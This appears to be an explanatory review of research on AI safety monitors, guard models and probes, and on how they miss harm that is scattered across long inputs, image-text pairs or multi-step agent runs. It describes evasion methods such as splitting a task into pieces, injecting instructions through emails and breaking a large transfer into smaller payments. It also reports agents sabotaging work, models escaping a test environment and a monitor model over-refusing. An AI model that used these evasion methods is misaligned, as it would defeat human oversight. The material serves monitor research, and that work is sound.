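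GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short texts and 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens. Most other models scored less than half as well at that length as they did in short texts. GPT-4.1, released a few months later, still scored about 80%. All of these models are now old. The pattern resembles the dilution effect in people, but a model may fail to find the sentence, whereas the people in the 1981 study had read every detail.

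*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) has a model read hundreds of short items, make an easy judgment about each, and answer a question about the totals, such as which category is most common. No single item contains the answer, so finding the right passage does not help. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Such models rarely have trouble with the individual judgments, so most errors probably came from missing items or miscounting. Adding up missing ticket numbers across a long run is the same kind of task.

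In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab wrote a harder version of Oolong, with questions that require comparing pairs of items. GPT-5 scored below 0.1% when it read the whole input at once. It scored 58% when it could write code to divide the input, call a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, on the parts, and combine the results. On ordinary Oolong questions, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 44% to 56.5%.

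The improvement must have come from the procedure, since the only added model was weaker. GPT-5 could evidently compare two items, but it could not work through all the pairs in a single reading. Newer models may well score higher on all three tests, but the number of pairs will still grow with the square of the number of actions. The payroll agent's six changes form only 15 pairs, while a day with 3,000 actions has about 4.5 million.

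### Harmless pictures with harmless captions

Pictures with text provide the cleanest test of conjunctive harm because researchers can check the picture and the text separately. The best-known dataset, from *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), contains 10,000 memes. The paper gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is an insult beside a picture of a skunk and a compliment beside a picture of a rose.

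For many of the hateful memes, the researchers added benign confounders, which are near copies made harmless by replacing either the picture or the caption. A classifier that uses only captions has to give the skunk and the rose the same score, and one that uses only pictures has to give the skunk the same score whatever the caption.

People classified 84.7% of the memes correctly. A classifier that used only the caption was correct on 59.2%, and averaging separate scores for the picture and the caption gave 59.7%. The best model that processed the picture and caption together reached 64.7%. The winner of a public competition later that year reached 73.2%.

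Newer models have closed most or all of this gap. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores, which combine the share of hateful memes caught with the share of alarms that are correct. GPT-5.1 scored 0.878, Gemini 3 Pro 0.872 and the guard model GuardReasoner-VL 0.868. If half the memes are hateful, as in the original test set, and the two kinds of error are about equally common, these scores are at least as good as human performance. But the memes have been public since 2020, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Flagging every meme in a balanced set would give an F1 of 0.67, and three of the guard models scored about that or slightly less.

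Judging a meme is also easier than handling a real request, because the model only has to answer a direct question about whether the meme is hateful. In SIUO, a set of 167 pictures with questions introduced in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (Siyin Wang, Xingsong Ye and colleagues, 2025), the model has to notice a danger that nobody asked about. In one case, the user asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet "with both hands", and the picture suggests that the friend may not have the use of both hands. Other cases involve physical danger, such as a challenge to eat 1,000 burgers in 24 hours. In the original tests, GPT-4V gave a safe answer only about half the time.

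*HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers every combination of safe and unsafe pictures and texts, including cases where a safe picture and a safe text are harmful together. Xiao, Cui and colleagues ran both tests on four open models in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

| Model | SIUO | HoliSafe, safe picture and safe text | HoliSafe, safe picture and unsafe text |
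|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 70% | 91% | 80% |
| InternVL2 8B | 62% | 80% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 82% | 52% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 47% | 57% | 33% |

On HoliSafe, every model did 11 to 30 percentage points worse when the harm came only from the combination than when the text was openly harmful. The questions in the two columns differ, so the gap may have other causes too. Qwen3-VL, the newest of the four, did best on both tests, but larger versions were not always better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gave unsafe answers to 54% of SIUO questions, compared with 47% for the smaller one. The larger version of Gemma 3 gave fewer unsafe answers than the smaller one, 60% compared with 69%.

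### Noticing a danger without acting on it

Xiao and colleagues read 200 of the smaller Qwen model's unsafe answers, half from SIUO and half from cases with an openly dangerous picture. In 37% of them, the model had apparently not noticed the danger. In the other 63%, it mentioned the dangerous element but did not treat it as dangerous. In one such answer, it identified a mechanical item as a firearm and then explained how to swap its parts efficiently, so better image recognition would not fix that answer.

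The model's activations suggest that its tendency to refuse depended on surface wording. The researchers paired requests with the same picture and purpose, but one text was openly harmful and the other sounded innocent. The two requests were close together on a measure of meaning but far apart on a measure of the model's tendency to refuse.

Xiao and colleagues used this difference to change the model's behavior. They calculated the average activations for harmful texts that the model refuses and subtracted the average for harmful combinations that it answers. They then refined the result to have little effect on ordinary requests and added it to the model's activations as it processed new requests. Unsafe answers from the smaller Qwen model fell from 47% to 20% on SIUO and from 57% to 19% on HoliSafe's safe pairs.

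The share of SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the model was not simply refusing everything. Scores on tests of ordinary usefulness barely changed, although the ordinary requests used in the refinement came from one of those tests. None of these tests focused on harmless pairs that resemble dangerous ones, where false alarms would be most likely.

### Training a guard model to judge the combination

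A guard model that treats every unusual combination of inputs as suspicious would catch conjunctive harm, but it would also flag too many harmless requests to be useful. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to train a guard to tell harmful combinations from harmless ones. Their benchmark has 11,024 harmful requests to systems that generate video with sound. Each request combines two to four text, picture, audio or video inputs. Three experts checked every AI-generated input separately and each request as a whole. In 1,450 requests, every input is harmless by itself, so the harm is conjunctive. In another 7,224, some inputs are harmful and others are not, so the signal is diluted.

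Their guard, PerceptGuard, gives a risk score between 0 and 1. During training, it scores each input separately and then the whole request. Let j be the score for the whole request, m the highest separate score, and h the score of the harmful input when there is exactly one. Training adds one of three penalties, depending on how the request is labeled:

- Harmless inputs, harmful together: max(0, m + 0.2 − j)
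- One harmful input among harmless ones: max(0, h − 0.05 − j)
- Harmless inputs, harmless together: max(0, j − m − 0.05)

Suppose a text scores 0.10, a picture scores 0.15, and the two together score 0.12. If the combination is harmful, the penalty is 0.15 + 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.23, which pushes the joint score up. If it is harmless, there is no penalty. With a joint score of 0.40, a harmful combination would have no penalty and a harmless one would have a penalty of 0.20. The same separate scores may therefore need a high or a low joint score. No fixed rule for adding or averaging them can produce both results, so the guard has to learn from the content. When applying the penalty, training treats the separate scores as fixed so that the model can't reduce the penalty by lowering them.

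The penalties control only the difference between scores. Jiang and colleagues point out that a harmful combination with separate scores of 0.02 and a joint score of 0.22 incurs no penalty, even though the guard would miss it because it raises an alarm only above 0.5. Training therefore also includes the usual objective of labeling whole requests correctly.

The clearest evidence on conjunctive harm comes from 725 requests that each split a harmful event into an ordered series of fragments, because every input is harmless by itself.

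| Guard | Caught, split events (725) | Caught, all requests (11,024) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, a general model | 49% | 61% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 52% | 71% |
| PerceptGuard, ordinary labels only | 82% | 71% |
| With the three penalties | 87% | 76% |
| Also trained to explain its verdicts | 90% | 82% |
| Also trained to identify the type of attack | 92% | 86% |

The penalties added about 5 points to PerceptGuard's score on the split events. Without them, it was still 30 points ahead of GuardReasoner-Omni, so most of its lead came from something else, perhaps its training examples and labels. Those examples included 282 split events written as text and created with the same method as the ones in the test.

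The training data also contain a shortcut. Of the 5,118 training requests that combine text with a picture, only 3 are harmless, so a guard could score almost perfectly on them by flagging every picture that comes with text. PerceptGuard flagged only 4 of 75 simple harmless pairs, which shows that it did not learn this rule outright. But on a harder public set of 428 harmless pairs in which one half looks alarming, it flagged 43%. This was the lowest rate among the six guards tested, and the next lowest was 56%. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the version without penalties flagged these pairs, so some of the gain from the penalties may have come from flagging more inputs overall, whether harmful or not. On a separate test of 14,000 AI responses, adding the penalties raised false alarms from 3,132 to 4,404.

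The benchmark also tests dilution directly. Jiang and colleagues added one, two and then three harmless inputs to each of 100 harmful ones, which they left unchanged. As the number of harmless inputs rose, Qwen3-Omni caught 79%, 70% and then 60% of the harmful ones, GuardReasoner-Omni caught 73%, 59% and 56%, and PerceptGuard caught 76%, 89% and 79%. The two older guards behaved much like the people in the 1981 experiment. PerceptGuard's results show that training can largely prevent the effect, at least with up to four inputs.

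### Which weaknesses remain in newer models?

Models have improved most at simple updating. Leading models now handle a single cue perfectly if they can reason first, and they match people at judging whether a meme is hateful when asked to do so. They are still less reliable at combining several cues and at recognizing a harmful combination designed to look innocent.

*SingGuard* includes a set of attacks that hide a harmful request. Some split its purpose between a picture and a text that each look harmless, and others disguise it in other ways, such as scrambling parts of the picture. GuardReasoner-VL caught 92% of ordinary harmful requests with pictures but only 37% of these attacks. Qwen3-VL 8B caught 97% and 27%, respectively. The guard LLaVAShield caught 98% of the attacks, but about 4 in 10 of its alarms were false.

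Bai and colleagues trained three guard models of their own, partly on split requests. The smallest (2 billion parameters) and the largest (8 billion) each caught 92% of the attacks, but the one in between caught only 67%. The training therefore matters more than size, but it does not work reliably. The training and test attacks were also built in similar ways, so an attacker who splits requests in a new way might get past all three more often.

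Video with sound is harder still. Jiang and colleagues asked three recent models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, to judge 32,592 generated clips. At least two of the three models called a clip harmful in 49% of cases, while at least two of three human experts did in 76%. The models sometimes missed harm that was clear only from the picture and sound together. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, who knew what harmful scene each request was meant to produce.

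Most of the poor results on combinations of pictures and text come from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The strongest current models may do considerably better, but companies often choose small models as monitors because they are cheap enough to run on every message.

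## How well do monitors judge a whole agent run?

An agent's run is harder to judge than a picture with a caption because the evidence arrives over time from the user, the agent and the tools. An alarm helps most if it comes before the damage. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 runs that tests both whether a monitor raises an alarm and when. Its decomposition attacks split a harmful task into several requests, typically about seven, and its prompt injection attacks arrive through tool results such as emails. The benchmark also includes benign runs and runs in which the agent refuses to continue.

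### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues score a monitor's timing by whether its first alarm falls inside a harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the tool call that completes the attacker's goal.

In one run, the user wants the agent to steal financial data from a company called InnovateCorp. The user makes the requests one at a time, with unrelated harmless tasks in between. The run has 72 messages, numbered from 0 to 71.

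| Message | What the agent does | A first alarm here would be |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts an email designed to trick staff into giving up their passwords | Too early |
| 25 | Announces that it will send the email to staff | In time (the window opens) |
| 44 | Saves the passwords that staff sent back | In time |
| 51 | Logs in to the staff portal as an employee | In time |
| 68 | Emails the financial data to the attacker | In time (the window closes) |
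| 71 | Reports that the work is finished | Too late |

An unsent email harms nobody, so the window doesn't start at the draft. That is a sensible way to date the harm, though a security team would probably welcome an alarm at message 14. The window has a median length of 10 messages in split tasks and only 2 in injection runs, where the agent acts on the instruction almost as soon as it reads it.

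### Detection improves with history, but timing may not

The main comparison used Google's Gemma 4 26B as the monitor in four set-ups. The first reads only the agent's current message. The next two read the whole conversation so far, but one rates the overall purpose of the tasks and the other rates the agent's latest action. In the last, one call picks out suspicious quotes from the conversation, and a second call rates those quotes without seeing the rest. The shares in the table were measured with at most 10% of benign runs triggering an alarm.

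| What the monitor judges | Split tasks: AUROC | Split tasks: flagged at all | Split tasks: first alarm in window | Injection: AUROC | Injection: first alarm in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 62% |
| Overall purpose, with history | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
| Latest action, with history | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 95% |
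| Selected quotes | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 90% |

On split tasks, letting the monitor read the history raised AUROC from 0.904 to as much as 0.960. The 0.904 is already high because many steps in these runs look bad individually. At message 51, for example, the agent logs in with someone else's password. These split attacks are therefore not locally benign in Hu and Wang's sense. A monitor that sees only single messages would do much worse on the payroll theft with perfect tickets.

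Run length explains little of these results. It could also have inflated them, because half of the harmful split runs have harmless tasks mixed in and average 42 messages, compared with 28 for the benign runs, which gives a monitor more chances to assign a high score. But the other half average 30 messages, and on those the AUROCs for the first two monitors were almost the same as on all the runs, at 0.909 and 0.961.

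The monitors were much worse at timing than at detection. Even the best one raised its first alarm inside the window in only about half of the harmful split runs. That figure is somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best timing on the same runs they used for the evaluation. When they set the threshold beforehand on a separate tenth of the benign runs, and averaged over 500 random choices of that tenth, the share fell to 36% for selected quotes, 33% for the current message, 26% for the latest action and 4% for the overall purpose. The current-message monitor, which has no history, thus did better on timing than two of the three monitors that have it.

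Almost all the badly timed alarms were early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting the phishing email, searching for a target's login details or compiling a profile of a private person. Two concerned steps that were already harmful but had been labelled too late, and one was a false alarm. The sample is small, but it suggests that early alarms usually have some basis and that the timing score understates how useful these monitors are. The monitor that rates overall purpose lost most of its credit for a trivial reason, which is that it often flagged the user's request one message before the agent agreed to it. Counting only its scores on the agent's own messages raised its timing score from 17% to 41%.

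Asking the monitors for longer reasoning did not consistently improve them. With four other prompts, step-by-step reasoning raised Gemma's AUROC on split tasks by 0.013 to 0.036, but it slightly lowered the AUROC of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B and made Qwen's output 38 to 113 times as long.

### Why judging the action helps

The monitor that rates overall purpose did well on split tasks but barely better than chance on injection runs, because the benign injection runs contain the same kind of malicious instruction as the harmful ones. In the benign runs, the agent ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task, but a monitor that rates the content of the conversation still finds the instruction. Gemma gave 63% of these benign runs the highest possible score, so no threshold could keep false alarms below 10%.

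Gemma's AUROC rose from 0.521 to 0.985 when it was asked about the agent's latest action and no longer scored messages from the user or the tools. Both changes focus the monitor on what the agent does. Suppose an email tells the payroll agent to send Dana Ortiz's salary to a new account. The email is equally alarming whether or not the agent obeys, but only an agent that obeys will edit her bank details. Together, the changes lowered AUROC on split tasks by only 0.008.

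Guard models also did worse on injection. Llama Guard 4 had an AUROC of 0.913 on split tasks and 0.803 on injection, and Qwen3Guard had 0.897 and 0.634. None of the categories in their policies covers an agent that obeys someone other than its user. Giving Llama Guard a policy written for the benchmark made no difference on injection.

### When the agent refuses

Pramod and colleagues also tested whether monitors respond to what the agent does or to how alarming the run sounds. They copied harmful split runs up to the point where the agent first commits to harm, then replaced the rest with a refusal.

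On most of the models tested, monitors that judge the agent's action still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs where the agent refused, far above the 10% allowed for benign runs. They raised these flags while the agent was preparing, before it had done anything the benchmark counts as harmful. They almost never flagged the refusal itself, and usually gave it the lowest possible score.

On most models, the monitor that rates overall purpose made a different mistake, flagging 82% to 99% of the runs in which the agent refused. It usually scored the refusal itself between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. A refusal typically names the problem, such as fraud, and a monitor that checks for bad intentions can count that as evidence of them. The guard model WildGuard had the opposite weakness and rated responses as harmless when they contained a refusal.

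Action-based monitors can tell an agent that complies from one that refuses. In one set of 582 pairs of complying and refusing runs, where the refusal came at the final harmful step, the monitor scored the harmful step above the refusal in 561 pairs and tied in the rest. But it had already raised an alarm in 79% of the refusing runs. Many of those alarms were justified, because the agent had often done something harmful by then. Where an alarm was false, scoring the final step correctly came too late to prevent it.

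Alarms on runs where the agent refuses may not be mistakes, since the user was trying to misuse the agent and a company might want to know. If such attempts are rare, these alarms would add little to reviewers' work. It would be worse if the monitors flagged innocent people who do similar preparation, such as a security team that drafts a fake phishing email for staff training. The benign split runs are ordinary multi-step tasks, so the 10% limit gives little assurance about that group.

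### The limits of runs written by one model

Gemma wrote every new agent message in the benchmark and made up the tool results. For the split tasks, the researchers told it the attacker's real goal, so its writing could contain clues that real runs would lack. They rewrote 50 harmful runs without revealing the goal, and the purpose monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 of the originals. That makes an obvious leak unlikely, but it doesn't rule out subtler traces of Gemma's style.

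Reading the history also helped when other models acted as monitors. It raised AUROC on split tasks by 0.033 to 0.089 for all nine that ran both versions. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on Gemma judging its own writing, although all nine judged the same Gemma-written runs.

The windows for split tasks also depend on a model's judgment, because Claude Opus 5 decided where each one opens. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled 40 of the same runs and chose the same message as Claude in 27. The two mainly disagreed about whether an action was harmful at all. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful split runs, so the timing results exclude those runs.

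The results also depend on a lenient 10% limit on false positives. At a 2% limit, Gemma would have no usable threshold in five of the six combinations of its three main single-stage monitors and the two kinds of misuse, because too many benign runs receive the same high scores as harmful ones.

### Mistakes that begin early and spread

Harm can also begin with an honest mistake. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collects 596 runs with harmless instructions, working tools and no attacker. In 430 of them, the agent makes at least one dangerous mistake. For example, an agent asked to reschedule a meeting might skip checking the recipient and send private notes to the wrong person. Such a mistake may stay hidden for many steps while later actions build on it.

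Monitors had to judge whether a run was unsafe, which steps were at fault, and which of twelve kinds of mistake each step contained. A faulty step counted as found if the monitor's answer was within three steps of it. The table below gives F1 scores out of 100 on the 536 synthetic runs. The first column averages the scores for safe and unsafe runs.

| | Is the run unsafe? | Which steps? | Which steps and what kind of mistake? |
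|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.0 | 89.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 52.3 | 33.6 |

The people had trained with the team that labeled the data, which probably raised their scores. The models still had far more trouble finding the mistake than recognizing that something had gone wrong. That would slow an investigation, because a reviewer would have to search the run again to learn what happened.

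Early detection was even harder. The researchers cut off each unsafe run just after its first dangerous action and mixed these with partial safe runs. The published scores imply the following results for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete runs | 350 of 400 (88%) | 33 of 136 (24%) |
| Partial runs | 161 of 400 (40%) | 26 of 400 (7%) |

The model became more cautious about raising alarms but worse at telling the two groups apart, since the gap between the rates shrank from 63 to 34 percentage points. A complete run offers more evidence because it shows the consequences of the first mistake and often contains further mistakes. However, by the time the run ends, it may be impossible to take back a payment or a leaked document.

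HINTBench probably makes the task look easier than it is. Its synthetic runs come from only 30 scenarios, and it includes only runs that three human reviewers all accepted, so ambiguous cases are missing.

*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also tested guard models partway through a run. Its benchmark covers 12 categories of risk, including prompt injection, privacy leaks, made-up information and mismatched tool interfaces. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) lists TraceSafe among the benchmarks that include risks emerging over several steps. General language models did better on TraceSafe than specialized guard models, and larger models were not consistently more accurate.

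HINTBench had similar results. The best guard model scored 53.2 on detecting unsafe runs, and Qwen3Guard labeled nearly every run safe. But the guard models used their original prompts, which were not written to catch honest mistakes, so better instructions might help.

Chen and colleagues attribute guard models' performance mainly to how well they read the structured text of tool calls. Pramod and colleagues found little support for this in their own runs, where presenting each message separately instead of merging neighboring ones changed the guard models' AUROC by at most 0.019. In those runs, what the guard models were looking for seems to have mattered more than how the text was laid out.

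### Writing down the facts before judging them

A monitor has to find the relevant facts in a long run and then decide what they mean together. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) splits these jobs between two model calls. The first reads the whole run and writes a ledger, a neutral list of relevant facts such as payments, recipients and limits. The second reads only the ledger and rates how suspicious the run is from 1 to 5.

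The researchers tested this on an agent that reads a user's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. In one type of violation, the agent replaces a forbidden transfer of $9,500 with three payments of $3,100, separated by harmless messages. In the other types, it pays a misspelled address, pays the wrong person, or takes money from a budget the user did not approve. They added harmless searches to make some runs longer than 50,000 tokens.

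The suspicion gap is the average score of harmful runs minus the average score of matching benign runs. In runs of more than 50,000 tokens, a monitor using Claude Sonnet 4.5 that read everything at once had a gap near zero, so its scores barely distinguished harmful runs from benign ones. With the ledger, the gap rose above 1.5 out of a possible 4 for most types of violation. Haiku 3.5, the weakest of the seven Claude models tested, gained little on the types that require more complex reasoning.

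The ledger also prevented refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge between 80% and 100% of the split-payment runs, apparently because it misclassified the request as an attempt to get help with money laundering. It did not refuse when asked to extract facts from a log. But the neutral wording sometimes caused the second call to miss that three plain entries for $3,100 were a way around a limit.

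The comparison gives the ledger an advantage because the researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each type of violation, specifying what sort of fact the first call should look for. The ordinary monitor had only a general prompt, which even included the line "actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious". Some of the gain may therefore come from better instructions rather than from the two stages. In real use, nobody would know beforehand which of the four prompts to choose.

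### Tracing commands and checking permissions

Ordinary software can find some of the connections for the monitor. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of notes to an agent's run.

- Provenance links show where things came from. If an agent writes a file at step 12, makes it executable at step 40 and runs it at step 75, the note at step 75 points back to the earlier steps.
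- Security scanners flag known patterns, such as exposed passwords or changes to a firewall.
- A task contract lists what the job allows. A language model writes it from the user's request alone, and fixed rules then compare it with what the agent did.

In the payroll case, a provenance link could connect the $4,800 payment to the bank account the agent had changed that morning. If the agent's job was to process travel claims, the contract would not cover changing how long logs are kept. Each note gives the monitor a relationship it would otherwise have to work out itself, and detecting conjunctive harm requires knowing these relationships.

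The test used 1,037 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 did a system administrator's job while secretly pursuing a harmful side task, such as stealing passwords or weakening a firewall. Six cheaper models acted as monitors. Each selected suspicious steps and then rated them, with or without the notes.

The notes raised AUROC for all six monitors, by up to 0.21 for the weakest and up to 0.07 for the stronger ones. At a 5% false positive rate, the notes increased the share of attacks caught by up to 19 percentage points for the weakest monitors and up to 8 for the stronger ones, although one of the six did not benefit. Qwen3.6-Flash caught 51.8% of the attacks with the notes. The researchers had chosen these attacks to be hard to detect, but a monitor that misses nearly half of them still needs other safeguards.

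To find out why monitors failed, Ben-Levi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 classify 200 of the attacks each monitor missed without the notes. They then checked how many of those attacks the same monitor caught with the notes.

| Why the monitor missed the attack | Misses | Caught with the notes |
|---|---|---|
| It did not notice the harmful action | 621 | 149 (24%) |
| It noticed only part of a scattered attack | 34 | 7 (21%) |
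| It described the harm but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 | 63 (23%) |
| It recognized the attack but scored it too low | 272 | 86 (32%) |

With the notes, the monitors almost always noticed the harmful action, but many still explained it away or gave it a low score, so only about a quarter of the misses became catches. The picture-and-text models in the previous section similarly often mentioned a dangerous object without treating it as dangerous.

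Only 34 of the 1,200 misses involved a monitor that found some pieces of an attack and overlooked others. Some of the 621 complete misses may also have involved scattered attacks, but the table gives little direct evidence that the notes help monitors connect the pieces.

Tests that removed one part of the system at a time were also inconclusive. Without the provenance graph, the share of attacks caught fell from 51% to 44% for Qwen3.6-Flash but rose from 43% to 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 18% to 28% for GPT-4.1-mini. Removing all the provenance material lowered the share for Qwen3.6-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini and did not change it for GPT-4.1-mini. The tests used only 200 harmful and 200 benign runs, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

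Using a stronger model only to rate the selected steps achieved 84% to 91% of the AUROC gain from using it both to select and to rate them. Using it only to select steps achieved 21% of that gain in one case and none in the other. A company with a limited budget should therefore probably spend it on rating steps rather than selecting them. The researchers developed the notes on other attacks from the same collection, so the gains could be smaller against different kinds of sabotage.

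### What companies disclose about their own agents

AI companies use agents for their own research, including safety research, and have monitors review what those agents do. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary by the AI governance research organization GovAI, this monitoring is offline, meaning that a model reads the record after the agent has acted and people examine the runs it flags. This review can limit damage that builds up over many runs, but it cannot stop a harmful action that has already finished.

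As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published information about how they test their monitors. Both use synthetic attacks, which are artificial records of harmful behavior. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks get through later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught every case that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. Employees would be most likely to miss harm spread across many weak signals.

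GovAI recommends that companies report four figures: the share of agent activity that they monitor in each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. The first three matter together because the shares multiply. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, later filters keep 60% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they receive. Reviewers would then escalate 43% of all attacks, or 35% if the monitor covers only 80% of the agents' activity.

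Outside evaluators have begun to check such systems from inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, one employee of METR, an evaluation organization, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

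The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting more such assessments. Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also want the assessments to examine whether monitors cover the agent activity that matters and whether people review the alarms properly.

GovAI's fifth recommendation is that synthetic attacks should resemble those a misaligned model might attempt. If every synthetic attack contains a red flag, a company could report a detection rate near 100% with a monitor that would miss all six payroll changes.

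## How should scores from many steps be combined into one?

A company that scores every step of an agent's run needs a rule to combine the scores into one decision. Probes score every token, so a long input can produce a million scores. The choice of rule strongly affects which kinds of scattered harm the monitor misses.

### Six rules and two runs

Suppose honest steps score 0.05 on average, and compare two harmful runs of 100 steps. In the spike run, one step scores 0.95 and the other 99 score 0.05, so the signal is diluted. In the raised run, every step scores 0.15, so the evidence accumulates. Six common rules give these results, where s₁, …, sₙ are the step scores.

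| Rule | Formula | Honest run | Spike run | Raised run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.05 | 0.059 | 0.15 |
| Maximum | largest sₜ | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | largest eₜ, where eₜ = ½sₜ + ½eₜ₋₁ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest average of 10 steps in a row | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Attention weighting | Σ wₜsₜ / Σ wₜ | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
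| Cumulative sum | largest Sₜ, where Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − 0.10) | 0 | 0.85 | 5.0 |

The EMA halves the influence of earlier steps each time a new one arrives. Attention weighting uses a trained formula to compute each weight wₜ from the step's content. In the table, the bad step is assumed to get ten times the weight of any other. The cumulative sum is Page's CUSUM with a fixed allowance of 0.10 per step instead of a likelihood calculation.

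Five of the rules give the raised run 0.15, but that result is much more unusual under some rules than under others. Real honest scores vary from step to step. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of 10 steps has a standard deviation of only 0.016, and the average of 100 steps has one of 0.005. Measured in the standard deviations that apply to each rule, the harmful runs lie this far above the honest average:

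| Rule | Spike run | Raised run |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 18 | 2 |
| EMA | 16 | 3.5 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 20 |

The maximum misses the raised run because the highest of 100 honest scores would usually be above 0.15. The mean hardly changes when there is one very bad step. Rolling means do reasonably well on both runs. The EMA behaves much like the maximum because, with a factor of one half, it effectively averages over about three steps.

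In this example, the cumulative sum with an alarm limit of 0.5 also detects both, flagging the spike immediately and the raised run at the tenth step. But choosing the allowance requires knowing what honest scores look like. If honest steps in a busy department average 0.12, the sum rises by 0.02 per step and triggers a false alarm after about 25 steps.

### The cost of alarming on any step

If the scores are combined by taking their maximum, the monitor raises an alarm whenever any step passes the threshold, so every additional step adds another chance of a false alarm. If each honest step has a 1% chance of passing the threshold and the steps are independent, the chance of a false alarm in a run of 100 honest steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing that to 1% would require a threshold that only about one honest step in 10,000 passes, and the monitor would then miss many of the weaker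 harmful steps.

Alfano and colleagues deal with this by setting their probe's threshold on whole runs, because one false alarm can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. On new data, the probe flagged 5.4% of benign runs but 0.8% of the chunks in them (each chunk is a distinct request, action or explanation). Runs in the test set had about 19 scored chunks on average. If false alarms were independent, a 0.8% rate over 19 chunks would have flagged about 14% of runs. False alarms therefore probably cluster in the same runs, although differences in run length may explain part of the gap. Such clustering makes the 63% figure closer to a worst case than a typical one.

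### Google DeepMind's test on very long inputs

The most detailed comparison of these rules comes from Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs and short conversations, then tested the probes on inputs of up to about a million tokens, made almost entirely of ordinary code. In the harmful inputs, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. They separately tested the probes on conversations with several turns.

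| Probe or model | Long attacks missed | Long benign inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 3.28% |
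| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 9.84% |
| Rolling windows with attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The mean missed nearly every long attack because a request of a few dozen tokens barely changes an average over a million. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had seen the same weakness in probes for requests about biological weapons. To address it, they trained a probe on means but used the EMA to score new inputs.

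Attention weighting should help, since it can give the harmful request more weight. But the weight has to grow with the length of the input. In the spike run, a weight of ten raised the result from 0.05 to 0.13. In a run of 10,000 steps, the same weight would raise it only to 0.051. Training on short inputs does little to produce the enormous weights that a million tokens require. (Kramár and colleagues write that attention weighting flags too much on long inputs, but their results show the reverse, since this probe flagged none of the benign ones.)

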